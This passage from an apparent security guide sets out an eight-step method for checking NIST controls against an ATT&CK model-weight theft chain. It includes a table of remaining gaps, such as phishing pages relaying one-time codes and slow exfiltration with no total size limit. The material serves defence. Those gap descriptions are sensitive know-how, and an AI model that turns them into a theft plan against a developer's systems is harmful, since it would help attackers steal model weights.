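However, a careless check would be almost worthless. If the company only asks whether each step has a mapped control, even the low baseline passes. The check has to make the analyst explain how a control affects the theft:

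1. **Choose the baseline.** A developer that considers the loss of its weights catastrophic should take NIST's high baseline, and add an overlay such as SL5 if it expects attacks by states.
2. **Write down the theft in order.** For each step, include the alternatives. An attacker who can't phish an engineer might bribe one, and ATT&CK won't supply every alternative.
3. **Look up the controls for each technique.** Set aside the ones that appear almost everywhere, here SI-4, CM-6, CA-7 and CM-2. The company still needs them, but their presence says nothing about a particular step.
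4. **Write a reason for each remaining control.** The reason should name the enhancement or setting that affects the attacker, and say whether it prevents the step, slows it down or only raises an alert. If the analyst can't think of a reason, the control doesn't count for that step.
5. **Consider the mapped controls that aren't in the baseline.** Add them or record why not.
6. **Fill the gaps from elsewhere.** For steps that still look weak, search the enhancements, the families that CTID left out, ATT&CK's mitigations and the SL5 draft.
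7. **Set the values and test them.** The company should try the theft on its own systems with a dummy file, and change the settings if it succeeds.
8. **Repeat the check** when ATT&CK, the baseline or the company's systems change.

The fourth and seventh steps matter most because, as Bodeau and colleagues note, a control's effect depends on how the organization tailors, implements and uses it. To write a reason, the analyst must specify the tailoring, and a test shows whether the organization has implemented the control and uses it.

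The work is manageable. For the example, setting aside the four general controls leaves 111 of the 137 entries, of which 99 involve controls in the high baseline. At ten minutes each, the 99 reasons would take about 17 hours. The result might look like this:

| Step | Most useful requirement in the high baseline | What stays open | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Mail filtering (SI-8) and staff training (AT-2) | A fake login page can pass on a one-time code | Hardware security keys |
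| Valid Accounts | Multi-factor login (IA-2(1) and IA-2(2)) | An attacker may take over a session after login | Short sessions for staff with access to weights |
| OS Credential Dumping | Least privilege (AC-6) | Engineers may be administrators of their own machines | Separate machines for administrators |
| SSH | Rules for remote access (AC-17) | Some login keys may work without a second factor | A single gateway that always asks for one |
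| Data from Cloud Storage | Encryption of stored data (SC-28(1)) | An account that may read the weights gets them decrypted | Approval by two people (AC-3(2)) |
| Exfiltration over an encrypted channel | Blocking all traffic except approved kinds (SC-7(5)) | The cloud provider itself may be an approved destination | Approval of individual storage accounts |
| Data Transfer Size Limits | None that limits the total | Small pieces can leave for months | A daily limit (SC-7(10)) |

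Most of the possible additions are enhancements or settings that aren't in CTID's table. The mapping helps by making the analyst look at each step and consider controls they might not otherwise think of.

The mapping can also help decide what to work on first. With the general controls set aside, Data from Cloud Storage still has 29 mapped controls, while Data Transfer Size Limits has three (AC-4, SC-7 and SI-3). SI-3 covers malicious code, so it would do little against an attacker who uses an ordinary transfer tool. AC-4 and SC-7 depend on the rules the company sets for outgoing data. A low count doesn't prove that a step is weak, since one good control can be enough, but it is a sensible reason to check that step first. Here, that step is the limit on outgoing data, which would also slow down thieves who got in another way, as long as they send the weights over the network.
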